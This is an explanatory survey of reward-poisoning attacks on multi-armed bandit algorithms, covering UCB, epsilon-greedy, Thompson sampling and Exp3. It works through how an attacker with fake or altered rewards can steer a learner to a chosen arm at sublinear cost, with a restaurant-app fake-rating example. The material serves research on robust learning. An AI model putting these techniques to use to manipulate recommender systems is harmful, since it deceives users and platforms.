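# When a Bandit Learner Can Be Attacked at Sublinear Cost

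## Bandit learners, reward poisoning and how its cost is counted

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial. In each round, a learner, in practice a piece of software, picks one of a fixed set of options, called arms, and sees the reward for that arm only. It uses the rewards so far to choose the next arm. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out differently. Medical trials were the original application, according to Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, and websites now use the same methods to choose headlines, advertisements and search results.

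A bandit learner learns only from the rewards it receives, so anyone who can change the rewards can change what it does. In reward poisoning, an attacker alters the reward after the learner has chosen an arm, to make the learner almost always pick a particular arm, called the target arm. The total change needed depends on the learner and the problem, and ranges from tiny to large.

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an app that recommends restaurants. Each restaurant is an arm, each diner is a round, and the diner's rating is the reward. The owner of a mediocre restaurant wants the app to send nearly everyone to him. He cannot change real customers' ratings, but he can post ratings from fake accounts. Amazon sellers have done something similar. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues,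 2026) cites research that observed sellers recruiting reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunding their purchases in return for five-star reviews, sometimes adding a commission.

### Means, gaps and regret

In a stochastic bandit, each arm's rewards come from a probability distribution that does not change between rounds. There are K arms and T rounds, and T is called the horizon. Arm i has a mean reward μ_i, which the learner does not know and can only estimate by picking the arm. The arm's gap, Δ_i, is the difference between the best arm's mean and μ_i.

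Suppose that the app has three restaurants and that ratings run from 0 to 1. Restaurant A has a mean rating of 0.8, B has 0.7 and C has 0.5, so the gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Regret is the total expected reward that the learner loses by not choosing the best arm in every round. Each diner whom the app sends to B adds 0.1 to the regret and each diner whom it sends to C adds 0.3. In general,

R(T) = Σ_i Δ_i · N_i(T),

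where N_i(T) is the number of rounds, out of T, in which the learner picked arm i. If the app sends 10,000 of its first million diners to B and 5,000 to C, its regret is 1,000 + 1,500 = 2,500.

An app that chose restaurants at random would lose about 0.13 per diner for ever, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Always picking the arm with the best average so far does not achieve this. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example with two arms. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A learner that tries each arm once and then follows the averages has a 1/4 chance of drawing a 0 from the better arm. If it does, it never tries that arm again and loses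 1/4 per round on average from then on. A learner therefore has to explore, which means sometimes choosing arms that currently look worse.

How small regret can get depends on whether the problem stays fixed while T grows. For a fixed problem, good learners reach a regret of order log T (natural logarithm, here and below). A learner needs roughly log T / Δ² tries to detect that an arm with gap Δ is worse, and it loses Δ on each try, so the arm contributes about log T / Δ in total. With the three restaurants and T = 1,000,000, that is about 138 for B and 46 for C, ignoring constant factors. In the worst case, the gaps may be tiny. Two arms whose means differ by 0.001 are hard to tell apart even after a million rounds, and a learner that keeps picking the wrong one loses 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, which is the square root of T. Foster and Rakhlin prove that regret of order √(KT) is the best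 any algorithm can guarantee across all problems.

### How UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling choose

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, gives every arm a score and picks the highest. After trying each arm once, the version that most of the attack literature uses computes in round t

index of arm i = μ̂_i + 3σ √(log t / N_i),

where μ̂_i is the average reward that the learner has seen from arm i, N_i is the number of times it has picked the arm, and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. (For rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is always large enough.) The second term is an exploration bonus. An arm can score highly because its average is good or because the learner has hardly tried it, and Slivkins points out that either is a fair reason to pick it. In round 1,000,000, with σ = 0.5, an arm with 100 tries gets a bonus of about 0.56 and an arm with 10,000 tries gets about 0.056. The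 bonus of a neglected arm also creeps upwards as t grows, but only through the logarithm: the arm with 100 tries had a bonus of 0.46 back in round 10,000. UCB therefore never drops an arm for good, though it can leave one alone for a very long time.

Epsilon-greedy picks the arm with the best average, except that in round t it makes a uniformly random choice with some small probability ε_t. The schedule for ε_t determines how much it explores, regardless of the rewards. With ε_t = K/t, a learner with three arms makes only about 40 random choices in a million rounds. Slivkins analyses a schedule that falls more slowly, roughly as t^(−1/3). The number of random choices and the regret guarantee are then both of order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T is a million. That guarantee is worse than UCB's.

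Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the possible means of each arm. Each round it draws one value per arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the version in Liu and Shroff (2019), *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, centres each distribution on the arm's observed average and gives it a standard deviation of 1/√N_i after N_i tries. The draws for an arm with 100 tries scatter by about 0.1, and those for an arm with 10,000 tries by about 0.01. An arm with few tries sometimes gets a high enough draw that the learner picks it, so the learner explores without an explicit bonus. Foster and Rakhlin bound Thompson sampling's regret, averaged over problems drawn from the learner's starting belief, by √(KT log K).

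### What the attacker sees, changes and pays

The standard attacker comes from Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, and sits between the world and the learner. In round t the learner picks an arm, and the world generates a true reward r⁰_t. The attacker sees both the arm and the reward, chooses a number α_t, and passes on

r_t = r⁰_t − α_t.

A positive α_t lowers the reward, a negative one raises it, and α_t = 0 leaves it unchanged. The learner receives r_t and updates its averages without any sign that the reward may have been changed. The attacker cannot choose which arm the learner picks, and can change only the reward of the arm just picked. The target arm is not the best arm under the true means, since otherwise the learner would find it without an attack.

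An attacker who sees the chosen arm before deciding how to change the reward has an advantage, which much of the research on robust learners removes by making the attacker commit beforehand. Jun and colleagues justify assuming the stronger attacker by pointing to how large services work. One module chooses the arm, another collects the reward, and a third updates the learner, so an attacker can tamper with the reward where it is joined to the chosen arm or on its way to the update. They suggest that such an attacker could show readers of one political leaning only certain articles, or steer most patients in a clinical trial towards one treatment.

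An owner with fake accounts adds ratings without changing the genuine ones. He can rate any restaurant at any time, but his ratings must lie on the app's scale. The attacker in the standard model is more powerful in that he can change the reward in every round by any amount, but less powerful in that he can only change the reward of the arm the learner chose. The standard model is still the natural place to begin because it makes the cost simple to count.

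The attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes over all rounds:

C(T) = Σ_t |α_t|.

Other ways of counting cost rank the same attacks differently. Suppose one attacker turns a five-star rating into a one-star rating, and another takes one star off each of four ratings. Both attacks cost 4 under the standard count. If cost is the number of ratings changed, the first attack costs 1 and the second costs 4. Liu and Shroff also study a learner that updates in batches, such as a news site that collects clicks all day and retrains at night, with an attacker who edits the log before the update. In that setting they measure cost as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the first attack costs 4 and the second costs 2. For injected ratings, which replace nothing, Zeng and colleagues in 2025 measured both the number of fake records and the total distance between each fake reward and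 the true mean of its arm. In 2026 Zeng and colleagues counted only the records, because the expense comes from producing a fake interaction and depends little on how extreme it is.

### Efficient attacks and the line at sublinear cost

An attack is efficient if the learner picks the target arm T − o(T) times and the attack cost is o(T). Here o(T) means any quantity whose ratio to T goes to zero as T increases. The target arm's share of the rounds must therefore approach 100%, while the average change per round approaches zero. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and most other work on the subject use this standard. Liu and Shroff use a looser standard, under which the target arm need only take some constant share of the rounds.

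Three quantities that are o(T) appear below, next to one that is not.

| Quantity | At T = 1,000,000 | Share of T | At T = 100,000,000 | Share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 14 | 0.001% | 18 | 0.00002% |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| T to the power 3/4 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1% of T | 10,000 | 1% | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The two lower rows call for some caution. At a million rounds, a budget of T^(3/4) is about three times as large as a budget of 1% of T, although only the first is sublinear. The sublinear budget becomes the smaller one only beyond a hundred million rounds. The o(T) criterion describes how the attack cost grows with T, so an attack that meets it can still need a large budget at a given horizon if its constants are large.

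An attack counts as successful only if its cost is sublinear, because an attacker with a linear budget can always win. Suppose the attacker in the restaurant example targets C, whose mean rating is 0.5, and adds 0.4 to every rating C receives. C now appears to have a mean of 0.9, ahead of A's 0.8, and any no-regret learner will settle on it. The attack costs 0.4 for nearly every diner, or about 400,000 over a million rounds. Jun and colleagues dismiss this attack in a footnote because the better it works, the more often the attacker has to alter a rating. If ratings were capped, the attacker could report every rating of C as 1 and every other rating as 0, again at a cost proportional to T. Since such attacks would work against every no-regret learner on every problem, we learn nothing about UCB, Thompson sampling or the restaurants from their success. A program that ignored its ratings and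 always recommended A would be immune, but it would not be learning.

With a sublinear budget, the attacker is no longer guaranteed to succeed. On average, almost all of the reward information that reaches the learner is then genuine, and success depends on the algorithm and the structure of the problem. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) asks whether some problems protect at least one no-regret learner. It studies bandits whose arms share one unknown parameter, and calls a problem attackable, for a given target arm, when every no-regret learner in it is open to an efficient attack. It reserves the word "efficient" for attacks with sublinear cost because an adversary normally has a limited budget. In the restaurant example, an owner facing a linear cost has to keep paying in proportion to the app's traffic, whereas with a sublinear cost the average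 cost per diverted diner falls towards zero.

The learner's regret is linear in either case. Regret is calculated from the true means, so an app that sends nearly all of a million diners to C loses 0.3 on each, or about 300,000 in total. A good learner without interference would have lost a few hundred or a few thousand. Judged by the ratings the app receives, however, C is the best restaurant in town and the app's regret is small.

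## Why low regret makes a learner cheap to steer

A learner under attack still performs well as measured by the rewards it receives. An attacker can use this to limit the cost of the attack, and the limit is lower when the learner's regret is lower. The argument is simplest when the attacker knows every arm's true mean, though real attackers usually do not.

### From regret to attack cost

The attacker chooses a margin ε > 0 and never touches the target arm's rewards. Whenever the learner picks some other arm i, he lowers the reward by

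c_i = max(μ_i − μ_target + ε, 0).

The attacker lowers the rewards of every other arm until its mean is at least ε below the target's, and leaves alone any arm already that far below. If the owner of restaurant B (mean 0.7) wanted a margin of 0.1, he would take 0.2 off each rating of A (mean 0.8) and leave the ratings of C (mean 0.5) as they are. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack and use it as a baseline for attackers who know less.

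The learner sees only the reward of the arm it picks, so it cannot distinguish a run in which the attacker subtracts c_i from arm i's rewards from an unattacked run on a different problem, where arm i's mean is μ_i − c_i. In that unattacked problem, the target is the best arm. Ma and Zhou (2023) make the same observation in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* about bandits whose rewards follow an arbitrary sequence rather than a probability distribution.

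Now count regret in the false problem, using the false means. Each non-target choice adds at least ε. If the learner's guarantee limits its regret on this problem to R(T), then

ε × (expected number of non-target choices) ≤ R(T),

and so the learner makes at most R(T)/ε non-target choices on average. The attacker pays only on those choices. If c is the largest of his changes, then

expected cost ≤ c × R(T)/ε.

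For a no-regret learner, R(T) is o(T). Since c and ε are constants, the cost is o(T) and the learner chooses the target T − o(T) times, so the attack is efficient. The argument doesn't depend on averages, bonuses or random draws, so it covers UCB, epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and any other learner with a suitable guarantee.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) states a theorem that if a learner's regret without an attack is R(T), an attacker with a budget of order R(T) can force it into linear regret. A smaller budget is therefore enough against a learner with lower regret. For example, if the regret is of order log T, a budget of order log T is enough.

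### Two arms over a million rounds

In an example with two arms, the mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.5, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker's target is the second arm, and the learner plays T = 1,000,000 rounds. The learner uses a standard form of UCB, whose exploration bonus in round t is √(2 ln t / N) for an arm it has tried N times. Without an attack, it would pick the second arm at most about 690 times.

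With a margin of ε, the first arm becomes the worse one, and it is easy to see how often UCB can still pick it. Except in a few unlucky rounds, the arm's observed average exceeds its false mean by no more than one bonus, so its score exceeds that mean by at most two. The target's score is at least the target's mean. UCB can therefore pick the first arm only while two bonuses add up to ε or more. Solving 2√(2 ln T / N) ≥ ε for N gives

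N ≤ 8 ln T / ε².

*Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) gives the full proof, which adds a small constant for the unlucky rounds. The 8 depends on the size of the bonus. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a slightly smaller bonus and gets 6, with an added constant of about 4. At a million rounds, 8 ln T is 110.5, which gives these ceilings without the constant.

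| Margin ε | First arm's false mean | Change per choice | Choices of the first arm | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 44,200 | 19,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 11,050 | 5,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2,760 | 1,660 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1,230 | 860 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 440 | 400 |

An attacker can change the rewards less in total by making an arm look much worse than the target instead of slightly worse, because UCB then needs far fewer tries to rule it out. Raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the change per reward from 0.5 to 0.9, which is less than double, but cuts the number of rewards the attacker has to change by a factor of 25.

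Subtracting too little from the rewards can cost the attacker more than subtracting enough. If the attacker took only 0.3 off each of the first arm's rewards, that arm would appear to have a mean of 0.6 and would still be the best. UCB would keep picking it in at least about 989,000 rounds, so the attack would fail at a total cost of at least 297,000. Liu and Shroff prove that, against a learner with logarithmic regret, subtracting a constant from each arm's rewards works if and only if the constant exceeds that arm's lead over the target. At exactly 0.4 the two arms tie, so neither choice adds regret, and the regret guarantee doesn't determine how the learner divides its rounds between them. In simulations by Jun and colleagues with arm means of 1 and 0, subtracting 1.2 from the better arm's rewards worked and subtracting 0.8 did not.

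When there are several rivals, the attacker's cost adds up over all of them. Suppose the owner of restaurant C takes 0.4 off each of A's ratings and 0.3 off each of B's, so that both appear to have a mean of 0.4, against C's 0.5. UCB may try A and B up to 11,050 times each, so his total cost is at most about 7,700.

A learner that explores more than it needs to costs more to attack. Epsilon-greedy, with a schedule that guarantees regret of order T^(2/3), makes about 10,000 random choices in a million rounds. With two arms, about half of those choices land on the first arm regardless of its rewards. Each one costs the attacker 0.9, for a total of about 4,500, which is more than ten times the upper bound for UCB.

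Because rewards in this example cannot go below 0, the margin cannot exceed 0.5. If the learner accepted negative rewards, the attacker could use a larger margin, but only up to a point, because UCB tries every arm at least once and even a single very large change to a reward adds a lot to the cost. Jun and colleagues balance the two effects and find that, when the attacker knows T in advance, the best margin grows as √(log T), and so does the cost. In the example, a margin of 5 would lower the ceiling to about 47. A fixed margin therefore does not give the lowest possible cost. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that no attacker can steer UCB at a cost below the order of √(log T).

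### Learners with square-root regret

For some learners the only available guarantee is that regret grows no faster than about √T, whatever the problem. With two arms, where the better arm leads the target by μ_1 − μ_target, the general argument becomes

expected cost ≤ R(T) × (1 + (μ_1 − μ_target)/ε).

A larger margin still lowers the upper bound, but the bound stays above R(T), because here R(T) does not shrink as the margin grows.

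UCB has a guarantee of this kind too. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) quotes a bound of 8√(KT log T) + 3K for any problem with means between 0 and 1. For two arms and a million rounds, that is about 42,000. With the margin of 0.5, this guarantees only that the attacker's total change to the rewards will stay below about 76,000, compared with 400 from the logarithmic bound. The limit still grows sublinearly. At 100 million rounds it is about 874,000, so the limit on the average change per round falls from 0.076 to 0.009.

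Both calculations use the same learner, problem and attack, but their results differ because the square-root bound has to cover the worst possible gap. An arm with gap Δ adds at most ΔT to UCB's regret, since UCB cannot pick the arm more than T times, and also at most about 8 ln T / Δ. The smaller of these two limits is largest, at about 10,500, when Δ is about 0.01. *Online Learning* (2019) derives a bound of order √(T ln T) from the logarithmic one in much this way. The attacker in the example has created a gap of 0.5, where UCB's regret is far below its worst case. An attacker who knows that he faces UCB can base his budget on that lower regret, but one who knows only that the learner's regret is of order √T cannot.

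Ma and Zhou tested such a case on Exp3, a learner that picks arms at random and makes an arm less likely as its losses add up. In terms of rewards, the target always gave 0.5 and the other arm always gave 1, and the attack reported every reward from the other arm as 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 picked the target 1.5% of the time without the attack and 98.5% of the time with it. The attack's cost at horizons of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 was 185, 872, 3,670 and 14,500. The three tenfold increases in T multiplied the cost by about 4.7, 4.2 and 4.0, so the factor was falling but stayed above the 3.2 that pure square-root growth would give.

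For attackers who do not know the algorithm, Ma and Zhou show that this order of cost is unavoidable. Their proof turns on how slowly Exp3 can learn. If η is its learning rate, the expected number of times that it picks an arm is at least

T/K − ηT × (expected total loss it receives from that arm).

If a non-target arm's true loss is always zero, the attacker must add a total loss of about 1/(Kη) to it to reduce the number of times the learner chooses it to o(T). With two arms, a million rounds and η = 1/√T, that is 500. Exp3 with a smaller learning rate, of order T^(−α) for some α between 1/2 and 1, has regret of order T^α, and attacking it requires added loss of at least that order. An attacker who knows only the order of the learner's regret must therefore be prepared to add that much.

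### Four conditions

**The learner's guarantee has to hold for the false problem.** A program that always picks the first arm has no regret when the means are 0.9 and 0.5, but linear regret on the false problem, where the first arm's mean is 0.4. Liu and Shroff exclude such programs by assuming logarithmic regret on every problem instance. A guarantee may also require rewards on a certain scale. If ratings are either 0 or 1, subtracting 0.5 produces ratings of −0.5 and 0.5, which a real app might reject. The attacker can instead lower the mean to 0.4 by randomly turning five-ninths of the 1s into 0s, and the average change per choice is still 0.5.

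Most guarantees for stochastic bandits also assume that each arm's reward distribution stays fixed. The oracle attack preserves this because the attacker makes the same change every time, but an attacker who varies the changes over time may not. When rewards are unbounded, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) makes the rewards that the learner sees non-stationary, so the paper cannot prove a result that covers every no-regret learner. It can still prove an attack cost of order log T when the learner is known to use LinUCB.

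**The attack must work without changing the target's rewards.** An attacker who raises the target's rewards incurs a cost in nearly every round. Here, raising the second arm from 0.5 to 1.0 would create a margin of 0.1 at a cost of about 494,000, compared with 5,500 for lowering the first arm. Even a change of 0.001 each time the learner chooses the target would cost about 1,000 in total, more than the lowest-cost attack in the table.

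**The attacker has to see the learner's choice before he changes the reward.** If he must act before the learner picks, he has to lower the first arm's reward in every round in case the learner tries it. At 0.9 a round, his total manipulation is 900,000. Wang and colleagues note in their paper on linear bandits that several robust learners keep their regret sublinear against this weaker attacker whenever his total manipulation is sublinear.

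UCB is little safer against the weaker attacker, because it makes no random choices. Anyone who knows the algorithm and has seen all the rewards so far can calculate its next pick. The robust learners therefore choose partly at random, which doesn't help if the attacker can see their pick before acting.

**Non-target rewards have to fall far enough, and separately from the target's.** If the target's mean were 0.02 on a scale that starts at 0, the margin could be at most 0.02. UCB might then pick the first arm 276,000 times, and the upper bound on the attack cost would be about 249,000. A target mean of 0 would leave no margin. Zeng and colleagues show that an attacker who plants fake ratings before the learner starts, and whose target is near the bottom of the scale, must also promote the target to keep the cost near the minimum.

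In an ordinary bandit, the attacker can lower the learner's estimate of one arm without affecting the others, because the learner keeps a separate average for each arm. Wang and colleagues derive as a corollary that any arm of such a bandit can be the target, provided that the attacker can lower the other arms' rewards as far as needed. In a linear bandit, all arms share one unknown parameter, so a false reward on one arm also shifts the learner's estimates of the others, and pushing one rival down can push another up. For some sets of arms, no parameter leaves the target's mean unchanged and puts every other arm's mean below it. The attacker then has no false problem to present, so the argument does not apply.

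## Attackers who know neither the true rewards nor the algorithm

The oracle attack works only if the attacker knows the true means. In practice, he starts out knowing no more about them than the learner does. But he sees each true reward before changing it, so he can keep accurate averages while the learner's are distorted by the changes.

### Estimating the means during the attack

Jun and colleagues let the attacker work from his own averages, with an allowance for error. He knows that the learner runs UCB or epsilon-greedy, and he knows σ, the noise level of the rewards. The allowance is a confidence radius,

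β(n) = σ √( (2/n) · log(π²Kn² / (3δ)) ),

where n is the number of rewards he has seen from an arm and δ is the probability of failure that he accepts. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.31 after one reward, 0.053 after 100 and 0.0068 after 10,000.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of every arm's true rewards stays within β(n) of the arm's mean throughout the run. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an average of n rewards differs from its mean by β(n) or more is at most 6δ/(π²Kn²), and these bounds add up to δ over all arms and all values of n. The attacker needs a bound that holds for all n at once because he cannot know in advance how often the learner will have tried each arm when he has to act.

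Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker does nothing when the learner picks the target. When it picks another arm i, he subtracts the smallest amount that brings the average of arm i's reported rewards down to

(target's average) − 2β(N_target),

or nothing if the average is already that low. The target's true mean may lie one radius below its current average, and a later average may dip one more radius below the true mean. Subtracting two radii therefore puts arm i below any value to which the target's average will fall. The target keeps the highest average, so epsilon-greedy picks it in every round in which it does not choose at random.

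The attacker doesn't need to know the schedule of random choices, although he pays for each one that lands on a rival. If the learner explores with probability cK/t in round t, for some constant c, each arm gets about c log T random choices. Write L_i for arm i's lead over the target, which is μ_i − μ_target or 0, whichever is larger. Up to constants and log log factors, the attack then costs

log T × Σ L_i + σK √(log T).

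In a simulation with a lead of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the learner picked the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without it.

### The margin parameter Δ₀

Against UCB, a lower average is not enough, because an arm with few tries has a large exploration bonus. The attacker therefore adds a margin parameter, Δ₀, and holds the average of each rival at or below

(target's average) − 2β(N_target) − Δ₀.

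He leaves the opening rounds alone, in which UCB tries every arm once.

In an example with two arms, the means are 0.9 and 0.5, the second arm is the target, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = 0.25. For simplicity, every true reward equals its arm's mean. After the two opening rounds, UCB picks the better arm. The target has one reward, so the better arm's permitted average is 0.5 − 0.62 − 0.25, or about −0.37. Its two true rewards add up to 1.8 and the attacker needs them to add up to −0.75, so he subtracts 2.55 from the second and reports −1.65. UCB won't try this arm a third time until its bonus, 3σ√(log t / 2), makes up the difference of 0.87 between the two arms' averages, at about round 24 million. With Δ₀ = 0.1, that would happen at about round 117,000.

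Jun and colleagues' simulation against UCB shows the same pattern. Over 10,000,000 rounds, the learner picked the target in all but 2 rounds under attack and in only 156 rounds without it. The attack cost jumped near the beginning and then grew slowly.

The theorem for UCB is more cautious than the simulation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner picks each rival at most

2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T

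times. The argument looks at a moment when UCB returns to a rival that the attacker has already pushed down. The target's average can have fallen by at most two radii since then, so the rival's average is still at least Δ₀ lower. Its bonus must therefore exceed Δ₀, and solving 3σ√(log t / N_i) > Δ₀ for N_i gives the limit. In the two-arm example the limit is 25 choices, against the two that UCB makes, because the proof counts only Δ₀ and ignores the much larger gap that the attacker opens while his radius is wide.

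The total subtracted from arm i is N_i times the difference between its true average and the permitted one, which is at most

N_i × (L_i + Δ₀ + 4β(N_i)).

An oracle attacker with the margin Δ₀ would change the rewards by a total of N_i × (L_i + Δ₀). Not knowing the means adds at most four radii per choice of the rival. With σ = 0.1, that is at most 0.21 per choice if the learner tries the rival 100 times and 0.027 if it tries it 10,000 times. The bound on the total extra change grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of choices.

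If the attacker sets Δ₀ near σ, the total cost is of order log T × (Σ L_i + σK). If the attacker knows T in advance, a larger Δ₀ reduces the cost to order σK√(log T), just as a larger margin reduces the cost of the oracle attack.

An attacker who has to estimate the true rewards also can't rely on the learner's regret guarantees the way the oracle attack does. The rewards reported for one arm may include a single −1.65 followed by rewards that the attacker barely changes, and no fixed distribution produces that pattern. Jun and colleagues therefore had to prove their results separately for epsilon-greedy and UCB, using each algorithm's selection rule.

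### Attacking without knowing the algorithm

Liu and Shroff wanted one attack for all learners. Their attacker uses the same radius and the same true averages, but he estimates each rival's lead and subtracts the estimate. When the learner picks a non-target arm a, he lowers the reward by

(arm a's true average) − (target's true average) + β(N_a) + β(N_target),

or by nothing if this is negative. They call the method adaptive attack by constant estimation, or ACE. As long as the radii hold, the amount is never smaller than the true lead and never larger than the lead plus 2β(N_a) + 2β(N_target).

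The theorem assumes that the learner's regret is of order log T with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner picks the target T − o(T) times and the attack cost is at most of order

log T × Σ (L_a + 4β(1)),

where the sum runs over the non-target arms. The log T comes from the learner's regret, which limits how often it picks each rival. A footnote extends the result to learners whose only guarantee is one that holds across all problems, which for good learners is of order √T. A slower learner then costs the attacker proportionately more.

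"Any algorithm" in this theorem therefore means any algorithm with a regret guarantee that holds on every problem instance, the same condition as for the oracle attack. Requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability is a mild condition, because a learner whose expected regret is logarithmic also satisfies it, by Markov's inequality, with a constant 1/δ times as large.

The proof has a weak point because it borrows the argument for an attacker who always subtracts the same constant from an arm's rewards, which keeps the target ahead by a fixed margin. ACE instead subtracts an estimate that converges to arm a's lead over the target. As the learner pulls arm a more often, the two confidence radii shrink, and the target's margin shrinks towards zero. The reported rewards also drift while the estimates settle, and most regret guarantees do not cover drifting rewards.

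Against the UCB rule used by Jun and colleagues, this appears to change how fast the cost grows. After N tries, the rival's reported average lies about 2β(N) below the target's mean, which for large N is roughly 4σ√(log N / N). UCB's bonus for the rival is 3σ√(log t / N). Both shrink as 1/√N, so UCB stops favoring the rival only once 16 log N exceeds 9 log t, after about t^(9/16) tries. This rough calculation ignores noise and lower-order terms, but it suggests that a horizon 100 times as long would mean about 13 times as many choices of the rival. Under logarithmic growth, going from a million rounds to 100 million would add only a third. The attack is still efficient, because t^(9/16) is sublinear, but the logarithmic bound looks doubtful for this learner.

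Liu and Shroff's simulations are consistent with that reading but don't prove it. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, ACE's attack cost was slightly higher than the tailored attack's against epsilon-greedy and much higher against UCB. Liu and Shroff interpret the cost curves as confirming logarithmic growth.

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) analyses an attack of the same type that restores a lasting margin by subtracting twice the estimated lead. With means of 0.9 and 0.5, the better arm then settles at a reported mean of 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the target keeps a margin of 0.4. The cost bound grows as the smallest difference between the target's mean and any other arm's mean shrinks, and it gives no guarantee when another arm has the same mean as the target.

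### When rewards have a known lowest value

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the attacker doesn't need to estimate anything. In Rangi and colleagues' attack, he replaces the reward with 0 whenever the learner picks a non-target arm. He needs to know only which arm the learner picked, not the true reward, the means, σ or the algorithm. The learner then faces a fixed bandit problem in which every non-target arm has mean 0 and the target keeps its own mean, so the learner's regret guarantee applies directly.

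For a learner whose regret is of order Σ log T / Δ_i, the expected cost is at most of order

(K − 1) log T / μ_target².

With means of 0.9 and 0.5, this attack has the lowest cost in the previous section's table, so knowing the means would not have reduced the attacker's cost. Because of the division by μ_target², the cost can be much higher when the target's rewards are close to 0.

The attack that Ma and Zhou tested on Exp3 works in the same way, and they bound its cost for any learner built for losses that change arbitrarily. If the target's loss always stays at least ρ below the worst value and the learner's regret is of order T^α, the expected number of non-target choices and the expected cost are both at most of order T^α/ρ. The learner's guarantee carries over exactly because it covers any sequence of losses fixed in advance. It does not apply directly to ACE, whose changes depend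 on which arms the learner has picked so far. If the target sometimes has the worst loss, the attacker must also lower the target's loss slightly, and needs to know α, or an upper limit on it, to decide by how much.

### Attacking without seeing the learner's choices

All of these attackers see the chosen arm before they change the reward. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) removes that advantage. In each round of its model, the environment draws a reward for every arm, the attacker can change any of these rewards within the range 0 to 1, and then the learner picks an arm and receives the resulting reward. The cost of an attack is the number of rounds in which the attacker changes any reward, including that of an arm the learner does not pick.

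The oracle attack has linear cost for an attacker who knows neither the true rewards nor the algorithm. The blind attack instead makes all its changes at the start and has three phases.

1. For C₁ rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0, including the target's.
2. For the next C₂ rounds, he sets the target's reward to 1 and every other arm's to 0.
3. From then on he does nothing.

Zeroing the target's rewards along with the rivals' makes all arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps trying all of them and gathers many zeros for each. If the attacker lowered only the rivals' rewards from the start, the learner would soon stop picking the rivals and would collect few false rewards about them. After the promotion phase separates the target from the rest, the learner rarely returns to a rival often enough for genuine rewards to restore its average.

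Simulations used two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8, the lower one being the target, over 50,000 rounds. The version of UCB tested scores an arm by its average plus √(log T / N). The attacker first sets all rewards to 0 for C₁ = 34 rounds. UCB alternates between the arms, so each gets 17 tries, an average of 0 and a score of √(10.8/17), or about 0.8. The target then receives a reward of 1 in each of the next C₂ = 66 rounds, which raises its average to about 0.8 and its score to about 1.2. After the attack ends, the target's average stays near its true mean of 0.8, and its bonus keeps its score above 0.8. The better arm's score remains at about 0.8, because UCB no longer tries it and this bonus does not grow with t. The attacker changes rewards in only 100 of the 50,000 rounds. The attack cost, which counts only changes to rewards the learner receives, is about 42.

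Xu and colleagues prove that, for suitable C₁ and C₂, the attacker changes at most of order K log T / μ_target² rounds and UCB picks the target in all but that many rounds, with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

### Learners that decide from averages and counts

The blind attack depends on how the learner stores what it has seen. Xu and colleagues define a mean-based learner by three conditions:

- The probability of picking each arm depends only on the arms' average rewards and on how often the learner has picked each of them.
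- Raising an arm's average never lowers the probability of picking it.
- If an arm's average is not the highest, more tries with the same average never raise the probability of picking it.

UCB meets these conditions because its bonus for an arm falls as the arm is tried more, and epsilon-greedy meets them because rewards affect its choices only through the averages. For rewards of 0 or 1, Thompson sampling draws from a distribution that depends only on an arm's average and count. A higher average shifts the draws upwards, and more tries narrow them, so an arm that looks second-best produces the highest draw less often. None of these learners weights rewards by when they arrived, so a hundred suspicious rounds at the start count as much as a hundred ordinary ones later.

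For every mean-based learner that has sublinear regret without an attack, the general theorem gives a problem in which some attack on o(T) rounds causes linear expected regret. The proof compares the blind attack with two easier problems that have the same two arms but different rewards. In one, the target always gives 1 and its rival always gives 0, and the attacker zeroes the opening rounds. After that, the learner receives the same rewards as in the promotion phase of the blind attack, so a learner that does well here must settle on the target during promotion. The other problem has no attacker. The target always gives μ/2 and the rival μ/4, where μ is the target's mean in the original problem, so a learner that does well rarely picks the rival.

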